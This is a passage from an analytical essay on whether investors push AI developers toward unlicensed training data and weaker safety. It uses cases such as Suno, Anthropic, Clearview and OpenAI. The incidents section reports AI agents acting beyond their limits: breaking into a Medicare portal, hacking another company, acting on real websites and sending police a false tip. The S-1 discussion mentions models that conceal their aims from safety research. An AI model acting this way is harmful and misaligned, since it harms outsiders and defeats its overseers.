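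Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Udio, Suno's main rival, in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its first investors. The record companies sued Udio the same day they sued Suno. Udio has admitted that it took audio from YouTube and that the recordings it trained on "presumably" included the labels', according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner followed in November. After the Universal deal, Udio stopped letting people download the songs they had made, and many frustrated users left. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* reports that Udio had about 25 employees and fewer users and less money than Suno, which weakened its position in negotiations. Suno's deal with Warner still let paying users download songs, within limits.

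Both companies had venture money when they copied the music, so comparing them can't show whether that money led them to do it. The comparison does suggest that more money and users help a company get better terms afterwards. Suno's users paid for subscriptions, which gave it revenue to share with the labels, though they could not pressure a judge as Uber's riders had pressured City Hall.

Udio's managers may also have wanted a closer partnership with the industry. WBUR compares Udio with Lyft, which presented itself as the friendlier alternative to Uber.

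Udio has signed licensing deals, but Sony, the only major label that has not settled with it, sued it again in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, with potential damages of about $4.5 billion. Sony argues that Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" shows that it should have had licences from the start. Courts deciding whether copying was fair consider its effect on the market for the work, which can include the market for licences. Signing deals with some owners may therefore strengthen the case of those who refuse.

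### What Anthropic paid for

The record labels first tried to add their claim about YouTube downloads in September 2025, weeks after Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. That case had shown that a developer could win the argument about training and still owe a large sum for how it obtained the material.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it used to train its model Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and throw away the paper copies. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

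Anthropic settled before a trial over damages. It agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The maximum legal damages for those books would have been about $72 billion. The same month the two sides published the terms, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was about 12% of that round and less than 1% of the company's value.

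Anthropic paid perhaps a hundred times the shop price of a copy for each book. A penalty of that size would frighten a small company that couldn't raise more money, but Anthropic could pay it without giving up its business or its models. If Suno paid the same amount per work for the 60,202 recordings in the second lawsuit, it would owe about $180 million, or 3% of its latest valuation. A million recordings would cost it $3 billion.

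Alsup's ruling on training may not help Suno much. He called Anthropic's use of books "spectacularly" transformative, partly because Claude's answers did not resemble the books. The record labels argue that Suno's songs compete directly with the recordings Suno trained its model on.

According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021, before the company announced its first funding round that May. That timing doesn't fit a simple story of investors pushing founders to break the law. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype known for funding research on the dangers of AI, led the round rather than a conventional venture fund. The founders may still have expected to need to impress investors quickly, but Alsup attributed the choice to download pirated books to a wish to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business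 slog".

Once Anthropic had more money, it spent millions of dollars on printed books to scan. Funding therefore seems to have let it afford a lawful way to acquire books, although it kept its pirated copies.

The settlement covered only books. In August 2026, music publishers owned by Sony and Warner sued Anthropic over lyrics and sheet music, which they say came partly from the same pirate libraries. They also sued Amodei and Mann personally, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

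### Clearview AI paid in shares

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Police officers can upload a picture of a stranger and search for other photographs of the same face. Peter Thiel invested $200,000 in 2017. Lawsuits followed soon after the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. In July 2021, while many of those cases were still open, investors put in another $30 million at a valuation of $130 million.

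Between 2022 and 2024, privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million. The fines totaled about three times what the company had raised in 2021. Clearview had no office in the European Union, argued that the regulators had no authority over it and did not pay.

Clearview could not easily ignore lawsuits under Illinois law, which lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation when a company collects data about their faces without consent. Its database covered so many people that the company could not have paid even a small fraction of the possible total. In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing not to sell most private American companies access to the database.

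In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement of a national class action against Clearview that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's estimated value of $225 million. The victims would be paid if Clearview went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed representative could instead choose to take a share of Clearview's revenue for a limited time.

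This settlement costs investors part of their stakes even though none of them is liable. If all stakes shrink in proportion, an investor who owned 10% of Clearview would now own 7.7%. Without the settlement, victims might have received almost nothing, because the company was unable to pay. But it also gives victims a financial interest in Clearview's growth, which depends on more police forces searching for faces. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, partly because it did not require the company to stop what it was doing.

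Clearview raised little money by the standards of AI, and it built its database before raising most of it. Like Zenefits, it appears to have had a founder who was willing to take the legal risk before investors put in much money. But newspapers had already reported the lawsuits when investors funded Clearview in 2021, and that money kept the company going.

### Character.AI's investors were paid first

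Character.AI raised its money before anyone sued it over harm to users. The company lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, famous people or companions. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google, where they felt managers were too cautious about releasing chatbots. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round in March 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion.

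In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's two founders and part of its research team, and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology. The money bought out the investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Investors in the 2023 round received about two and a half times their money in less than 18 months.

Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Other families then sued, alleging that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves or talked to them about sex.

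Google's wish to rehire Shazeer explains the deal better than a plan to escape liability does, even though the investors were paid before these claims arrived. The families had reason to pursue Google because it had long-standing ties to the founders and could pay far larger damages than Character.AI.

No general rule required a company to get approval before offering a companion chatbot to teenagers, and when Garcia sued, it was unclear whether the law treated a chatbot's replies as a product or as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the replies as protected speech.

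Character.AI added a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, along with warnings and reminders about time spent on the service. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

The lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from legislators therefore seem to have changed the product considerably, but only after the children had been harmed. It is less clear whether venture money caused the original lack of protection. The founders were frustrated with Google's caution before the investment, which suggests that investors chose founders who already wanted to be less cautious. Investors who paid for rapid growth also had little reason to ask for limits on how long teenagers could talk to a chatbot.

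### Similar copying without venture money

If pressure from venture funds explains why AI developers copied without permission, developers without venture capital should have behaved differently. Midjourney, an image-generation company, is the clearest test because its founder, David Holz, chose to fund its growth with subscriptions instead of venture capital.

Midjourney trained on pictures from across the internet, and its founder, David Holz, acknowledged in 2022 that it had not sought permission from living artists. He said there was no practical way to trace the owners of a hundred million images. Artists sued the company in 2023, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in 2025. The studios complain that Midjourney produces pictures of characters such as Darth Vader whenever users ask for them.

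Meta, which funds its AI from advertising revenue, took books from some of the same pirate libraries as Anthropic. Court documents show its staff first discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then abandoned the idea. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but only because the authors who sued had not provided enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought such training would be illegal in many other cases.

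A group of independent musicians alleges that Google trained its Lyria 3 music generator on 44 million clips without permission. Google is the fourth AI developer the group has sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026).

| Developer | Source of money | Disputed training material | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Venture investors | Recordings from YouTube | Warner settled; other American cases continue; lost in Munich |
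| Anthropic | Venture and corporate investors | Books from pirate libraries | Won on training; paid $1.5 billion over pirated copies |
| Midjourney | Subscriptions | Pictures from the internet | Artists and film studios sued |
| Meta | Advertising | Books from pirate libraries | Won on training against one group of authors |
| Google | Mostly advertising | Recordings, as musicians allege | Musicians sued in 2026 |

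Venture money was evidently not necessary for this kind of copying. All five developers needed enormous amounts of material, and negotiating with every owner would have been slow and expensive. They also had a plausible legal defence, so their behaviour resembles Aereo's attempt to work within the wording of copyright law more than Zenefits' unlicensed sales. Competition and unsettled law could explain much of the copying, even without investors' influence.

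But five famous cases can't show whether venture-backed developers copied more often than others. The evidence is also uneven. The musicians have yet to prove their case against Google, whereas admissions or court findings have established where much of Suno's and Anthropic's material came from.

Venture capital has influenced the companies in the comparison too. Google and Meta both grew up with venture money. Holz had co-founded Leap Motion, a venture-backed maker of motion sensors, so he could have brought the habits of venture-backed companies to Midjourney. Venture funds may also affect companies they don't own. Meta hurried to catch up with OpenAI and other well-funded rivals, and a cautious competitor has less time to negotiate when others are already training on everything they can find.

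Established companies have sometimes shown more restraint. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built technology for identifying people by their faces but had decided not to release it. Clearview later sold a similar tool. Pollman and Barry's account of established firms would predict Google's restraint, because Google had a valuable reputation to protect. Yet Facebook (now Meta) identified faces in users' photographs without the consent that Illinois law required. It agreed to pay $650 million to settle the resulting lawsuit and, unlike Clearview, could pay in cash.

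### Companies that licensed first

Some developers obtained permission before training. Adobe launched its Firefly image generator in 2023, having trained it mainly on its own stock image library, along with openly licensed images and works no longer in copyright. Adobe was already large and profitable, and could promise to cover certain copyright claims against its business customers. Some contributors to the library complained that they had never expected their pictures to be used to train an AI model. Bloomberg later reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, including some from Midjourney.

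Venture funds have also backed companies that license their training data. Bria, an Israeli company that trains image models on licensed pictures and shares revenue with their owners, raised $24 million in 2024 and $40 million in 2025. Getty Images, one of its suppliers, was also an investor. Moonvalley, which makes video models from licensed footage, raised $84 million in July 2025 in a round led by General Catalyst. General Catalyst had signed the responsible-AI pledge in 2023, but it also had a commercial reason to invest, since Moonvalley appealed to film studios worried about lawsuits.

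These sums are much smaller than the $775 million or more that Suno raised in its three largest rounds. Investors may prefer companies that do not wait for licences, but this comparison is not enough to show that. Suno had far more paying consumers, and a company that sells specialised tools to film studios may need less money.

ElevenLabs is a closer comparison because it competes with Suno. The company, best known for artificial voices, released a music generator in August 2025 after signing licensing deals with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. But audiobook narrators had already sued it in 2024 over alleged copies of their voices. It also launched its generator two years after Suno, when lawsuits and the popularity of AI songs had given music companies more reason to negotiate.

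ElevenLabs' early investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned the Copyright Office about the cost of paying for training data, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who also backed Suno. These investors were evidently willing to fund companies with or without music licences. Rodriguez's reluctance to fund a licensed Suno was therefore not universal among venture investors, even those who backed Suno.

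## Whether investors reward or weaken safety at frontier developers

Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work, so investors can at least estimate what unlicensed copying might cost. The financial value of safety at a frontier developer is harder to estimate, because much of it is voluntary and many of the people it protects are not customers. An investor could see a careful developer as a more reliable business or as a slower one.

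### Who pays for frontier AI

Traditional venture funds can't supply the sums a frontier developer now needs. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to go public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October.

Much of Anthropic's money came from technology companies that also do business with it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, whose publisher holds a stake in Anthropic, puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. Google reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic. Both compete with Anthropic but also sell it computing power, so they can profit from its growth even if its shares do badly. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore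 have also backed Anthropic.

Public investors came last, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, passing the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The valuation in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) implies that the new shareholders got only about 5% of the company.

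Those buyers have little hope of a venture-sized return. For them to make 20 times their money, like the outlier in the hypothetical fund, Anthropic would have to be worth $30 trillion, roughly what the United States economy produces in a year. They own part of a valuable business and could still lose everything, so their position is closer to that of the Google shareholders who grew uneasy about self-driving cars.

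Anthropic's earliest investors made a venture bet, and most still hold their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, shows that existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of the 825 million shares then on offer, less than 3%. A fund whose Anthropic stake has outgrown everything else it owns is no longer well diversified, so it has a reason for caution that it didn't have at the start. It will also probably still own shares if claims for harm arrive in the next year or two.

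Anthropic's spending commitments, however, make it hard for the company to stop growing for a year while it works out whether a model is safe. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who presumably includes other contracts, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. The State of AI says Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

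### What OpenAI gave up for money

OpenAI is the clearest case of investors asking a developer to remove a constraint. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donors gave only about $130 million of the $1 billion they had pledged. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

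A cap on investors' returns might matter for safety because it can change which plan a fund prefers. A hypothetical fund has put in $10 million and can receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. A reckless plan has a 10% chance of making its stake worth $5 billion, and a careful plan has a 60% chance of making it worth $600 million. Without the cap, the fund prefers the reckless plan, which is worth $500 million on average against $360 million for the careful one. With the cap, the reckless plan is worth only $100 million on average to the fund, so it prefers the careful plan. Benchmark made more than 600 times its money on Uber, so a cap of 100 times could affect the returns venture funds hope for.

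The hardest test of the nonprofit board's power came in November 2023, when the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to go. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

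The board never said that it had dismissed Altman over safety, so the episode isn't evidence that investors overruled a safety decision. But it shows that a board's legal authority has little practical force when the staff and computing power can go elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Six months later Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control very powerful AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

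Investors then made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, and could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank led a $40 billion round in March 2025 and could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI finished the change in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. The change also removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

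The investors got less than OpenAI had first proposed. Its December 2024 plan would have had the nonprofit give up control. OpenAI abandoned that idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit foundation still appoints the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

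This is stronger evidence of a treatment effect than anything in Uber's or Zenefits' history, because the investors wrote the condition into the deal. But the condition concerned profit and ownership. It did not require OpenAI to test its models less, and no public record shows an investor asking for that.

### Money for companies that promise safety

Investors have also put large sums into companies that advertise their caution. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would not release a product until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people, and that this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised $1 billion that September from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and another $2 billion in April 2025.

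The investors agreed to wait years for any revenue, which suggests that venture capital does not always demand a quick launch. But they may have been backing Sutskever rather than safety. He had helped create the technology behind modern AI and could probably have raised a fortune for a reckless company too. In late 2025 he also said that he might release his company's technology in stages after all, partly so that people could see what it could do.

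A few startups sell AI safety products or services. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Irregular tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and its customers include frontier developers.

| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $110 billion | $730 billion before the new money |
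| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion |
| Irregular | September 2025 | $80 million | $450 million |

Goodfire and Irregular together raised less than 0.3% of what Anthropic collected in its listing. A large gap is expected, since testing a model costs far less than training one. The more important limit is that venture funds back safety work only when somebody will buy it. A bank will pay to stop strangers from tricking its chatbot, and a developer will pay to find a flaw before its customers do. But there is no obvious buyer for tests that mainly protect people who are not customers of any company involved.

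### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and built constraints into the company before it had much to lose. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must also consider the interests of people the company affects.

That duty alone is a weak constraint, because directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual way of choosing directors, in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven founders share control of a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

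Public shareholders therefore cannot elect anyone against the wishes of both groups. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that selling more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1% while their special share remains in force. Ordinary voting shareholders gain influence if the founders disagree, because the special share's votes then generally follow theirs. The company's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

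This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, but also protects the founders from investors who want them to stop. Dyck and colleagues found that, in ordinary start-ups, alleged fraud was more common where founders controlled the board. The trust is supposed to provide the check that investors gave up, but its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that it looks to him like a competent governance body rather than one that specialises in AI safety.

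Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duties might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. PitchBook analysts (2026) scored its governance 8.0 but thought the details in the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. They seemed to care mostly about whether the structure was simple and settled.

Demand for Anthropic's shares outweighed any discount investors applied because of its safeguards. The company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. But its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was reason enough for investors to want the shares. Without an otherwise identical company that lacked Anthropic's trust, nobody can tell whether investors paid more because of the safeguards, paid less because of them or ignored them.

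### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

A company has good reason to describe every serious risk before it sells shares, since securities law lets buyers sue over omissions. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without proper safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have become better at concealing their aims, and Anthropic says its ability to measure the problem may decline as a result.

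Investors who bought the shares did not necessarily think such a disaster unlikely. If AI killed everyone, investors who had avoided Anthropic would be no better off than those who had bought its shares. The price can only reflect what the shares will be worth if people survive, so the stock market cannot discipline a company over the worst risk it describes. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing has little about the dangers to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

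For lesser disasters, the problem is the one Shavell described, in which whoever causes the harm cannot pay for it. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic accident. Anthropic itself is far better able to pay than a start-up with $80 million. It could afford $1.5 billion over pirated books, and its cash before the listing plus the proceeds comes to roughly $200 billion. Its $1.5 trillion valuation would help victims less, because the share price would collapse on news of the accident.

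Anthropic is less open about what safety might cost its shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to give up money to reduce that danger. He reads Anthropic as willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company, but willing to slow down developing more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also describes using AI to speed up its own AI research as central to its business, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

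Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded firmer when he rang the opening bell at Nasdaq. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes his promise to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems are safe, and his statement that Anthropic "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting about it to investors. The two positions can be reconciled if Anthropic would delay one dangerous model by itself but would not hold back its whole research programme. Investors cannot know how long a delay the founders would tolerate, and the founders do not have to tell them because they hold 50.1% of the vote.

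### When profit pays for safety

Profit alone can give companies a reason to spend money on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how strong that reason is when one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. When that happens, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty. The developer pays nothing directly, and has a reason to invest in safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

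The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost for each sale is

*a* + *b*/*s*^*β*

where *s* is the total amount of safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them. More training always helps, but each unit helps less than the one before. The agency therefore aims for a total of

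*s* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where *λ* is the price of a unit of training and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs.

Suppose *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 100, so that each agency wants 10 units. If the developer has supplied the equivalent of 4, the agency adds 6. If the developer supplies 7, the agency adds only 3, and customers are no safer. The developer's work raises the total only once it exceeds 10 units.

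Competition makes the agencies spend more than would maximize their combined profit. With five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1), industry profit would be highest at about 5.2 units of training per agency. Each agency buys 10 because lower costs let it take sales from the other four, and it ignores their losses. In this example, Tsoy calculates that about 9.2 units would be best for profits and customers' purchases together. However, adding competitors shrinks each agency's sales, so each finds less training worth buying.

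The developer has a weaker incentive to test. Suppose an extra $10 million of testing would save five agencies $4 million each, or $20 million in total. If the developer can capture only 40% of that through higher fees, it would gain $8 million, which is less than the testing costs, so it skips the test. The agencies would be willing to pay for the testing jointly, but they negotiate separately, so none of them has a reason to go first.

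This result supports investors who say that safety sells, but only when accidents hurt the customer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the paper's main measure of welfare does not count the harm that accidents do to consumers. An AI agent's theft of a stranger's data counts only if it leads to a fine or drives customers away. The model also has competing businesses that use AI but only one developer, so it cannot show whether the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them safer.

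### Incidents and lawsuits in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The victims were the kind of outsiders that the model leaves out. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October.

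Anthropic admitted in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. Anthropic's trust and founder control did not prevent a delay much like OpenAI's, although a tip that the police marked as spam is much less serious than a breach of a health-data system.

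Anthropic gave up more in its response. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it harder to see how a model behaves in realistic conditions. It announced this on 9 October, 17 days before it published its S-1. Concern for safety would explain the decision, but so would the listing, since a company about to sell $81 billion of shares has a strong reason to disclose a problem and be seen to fix it. In this case, investors may have encouraged Anthropic to be open about the problem without asking it to.

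The number of published incidents doesn't show which company is safer, because a company that looks harder for incidents and is more willing to admit them will report more. No public evidence connects OpenAI's silence about Medicare to its investors, and companies with every kind of owner delay giving bad news to governments.

In November California sued OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports the case, described it as a suit over knowingly building AI models without safeguards, an accusation that remains unproved. A year earlier, the state's attorney general had allowed OpenAI to restructure after winning promises about safety.

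Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund argue that the companies break California's unfair-competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. To show that they have been injured themselves, the nonprofits say the threat has forced them to divert money and staff from other work.

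Six days after the nonprofits sued, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had planned to ask. An order to freeze development would have badly damaged Anthropic's prospects, so the investors probably thought the court was unlikely to grant one.

### Investors, rivals and founders

The five defendants in that suit have very different sources of funding. Google and Meta pay for AI mostly out of advertising revenue, so investors can't pressure them by threatening to withhold the next funding round. If the nonprofits are right that all five build dangerous systems too quickly, pressure from venture investors cannot be the whole reason. Competition is the obvious alternative, but it is hard to separate from investment because a developer that falls behind will struggle to raise money for the computing power it needs to catch up.

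Anthropic's best-known safety promise shows how hard it is to isolate the influence of investors. In 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it pledged to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It replaced that pledge in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the natural inference from the timing, that money drove the change. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, gave Time magazine a different reason: it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors raced ahead.

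Kaplan's explanation is self-interested but plausible. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. No investor is known to have asked Anthropic to drop the pledge, but none needed to, since the founders knew roughly how much a long pause would reduce the company's value.

The need for capital has changed at least one of Anthropic's principles. In 2024 it refused to let Saudi Arabia buy a stake that a bankrupt shareholder was selling. In July 2025, in a message to staff that Wired published, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He disliked the idea but thought Anthropic could not easily stay at the frontier without the large sums those states could invest. Competition with other developers created the need for money that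 investors supplied, and no investor had to persuade Anthropic to change its position.

Founders' own beliefs matter most when they turn down something profitable. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters reported in March that some investors were pressing for a compromise. Anthropic went to court instead, and by November investors valued it at about four times its February valuation.

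This is the best evidence that a developer can keep to a limit against its shareholders' wishes. It also shows why the damage to the developer depends on the limit. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer but could still build its next model and sell it to everyone else, whereas stopping work on that model would have given its rivals time to overtake it.

A limit that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of it. Such an agreement would cost OpenAI's investors much less than a pause by OpenAI alone, and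 it might suit a company that is already near the front. On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures on OpenAI's suggested measure, which tests how well a model predicts text. He offered to cooperate but warned that developers could easily game the measure.

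## Investor-funded campaigns to shape AI law

AI investors have mostly campaigned against new rules, trying to keep states from passing strict safety laws or to soften the ones that pass. Uber, Airbnb and the fantasy-sports companies, by contrast, needed to change existing rules that stood in their way. In Pollman and Barry's terms, the AI campaigns are closer to ordinary lobbying than to regulatory entrepreneurship, because they protect a business that is already legal. But Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders put $50 million into one political network within six months, which is a large sum for a venture firm.

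### California's SB 1047

The campaign grew out of a 2024 fight in California over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers whose failure to take reasonable care caused a catastrophe.

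Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Y Combinator and more than 100 founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their software. The criminal penalty actually applied to false statements a company made to the state under oath, and legislators removed it that August. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

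Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press mentions "fierce industry opposition". The investors' main complaint was that the bill would crush small companies, while Newsom's stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He may have had other reasons, but the veto message is poor evidence that the small-company argument persuaded him.

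### The case for "Little Tech"

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published their "Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024, while California was still debating the bill. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups. Their best argument is that fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden on small companies. Suppose a safety law costs any developer $2 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. A law written with Google in mind could therefore leave Google with fewer competitors.

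In Andreessen Horowitz's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, described the burden of regulation from a board member's perspective. He said a typical AI start-up might have seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Writing an impact report is a major project for such a team, he said, and some start-ups would stay out of a regulated market rather than write one.

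The firm would instead regulate what people do with AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), who heads the firm's AI policy, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. Perault would give prosecutors more technical training rather than regulate developers. Appenzeller adds that strict American rules would not stop criminals, who can download a capable Chinese model.

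The hammer is a convenient example, but American law also controls how companies design and make drugs, aircraft and cars, because faulty ones should be found before they kill people. Rules about use also work best when there is a user to blame, and there was none when ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. Perault could reply that existing law might make OpenAI pay, which would work for a modest hack but not for a catastrophe.

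### Checking the numbers

Perault's essay does not estimate compliance costs, so its argument depends on its logic. The firm's figures mostly concern which companies a law should cover.

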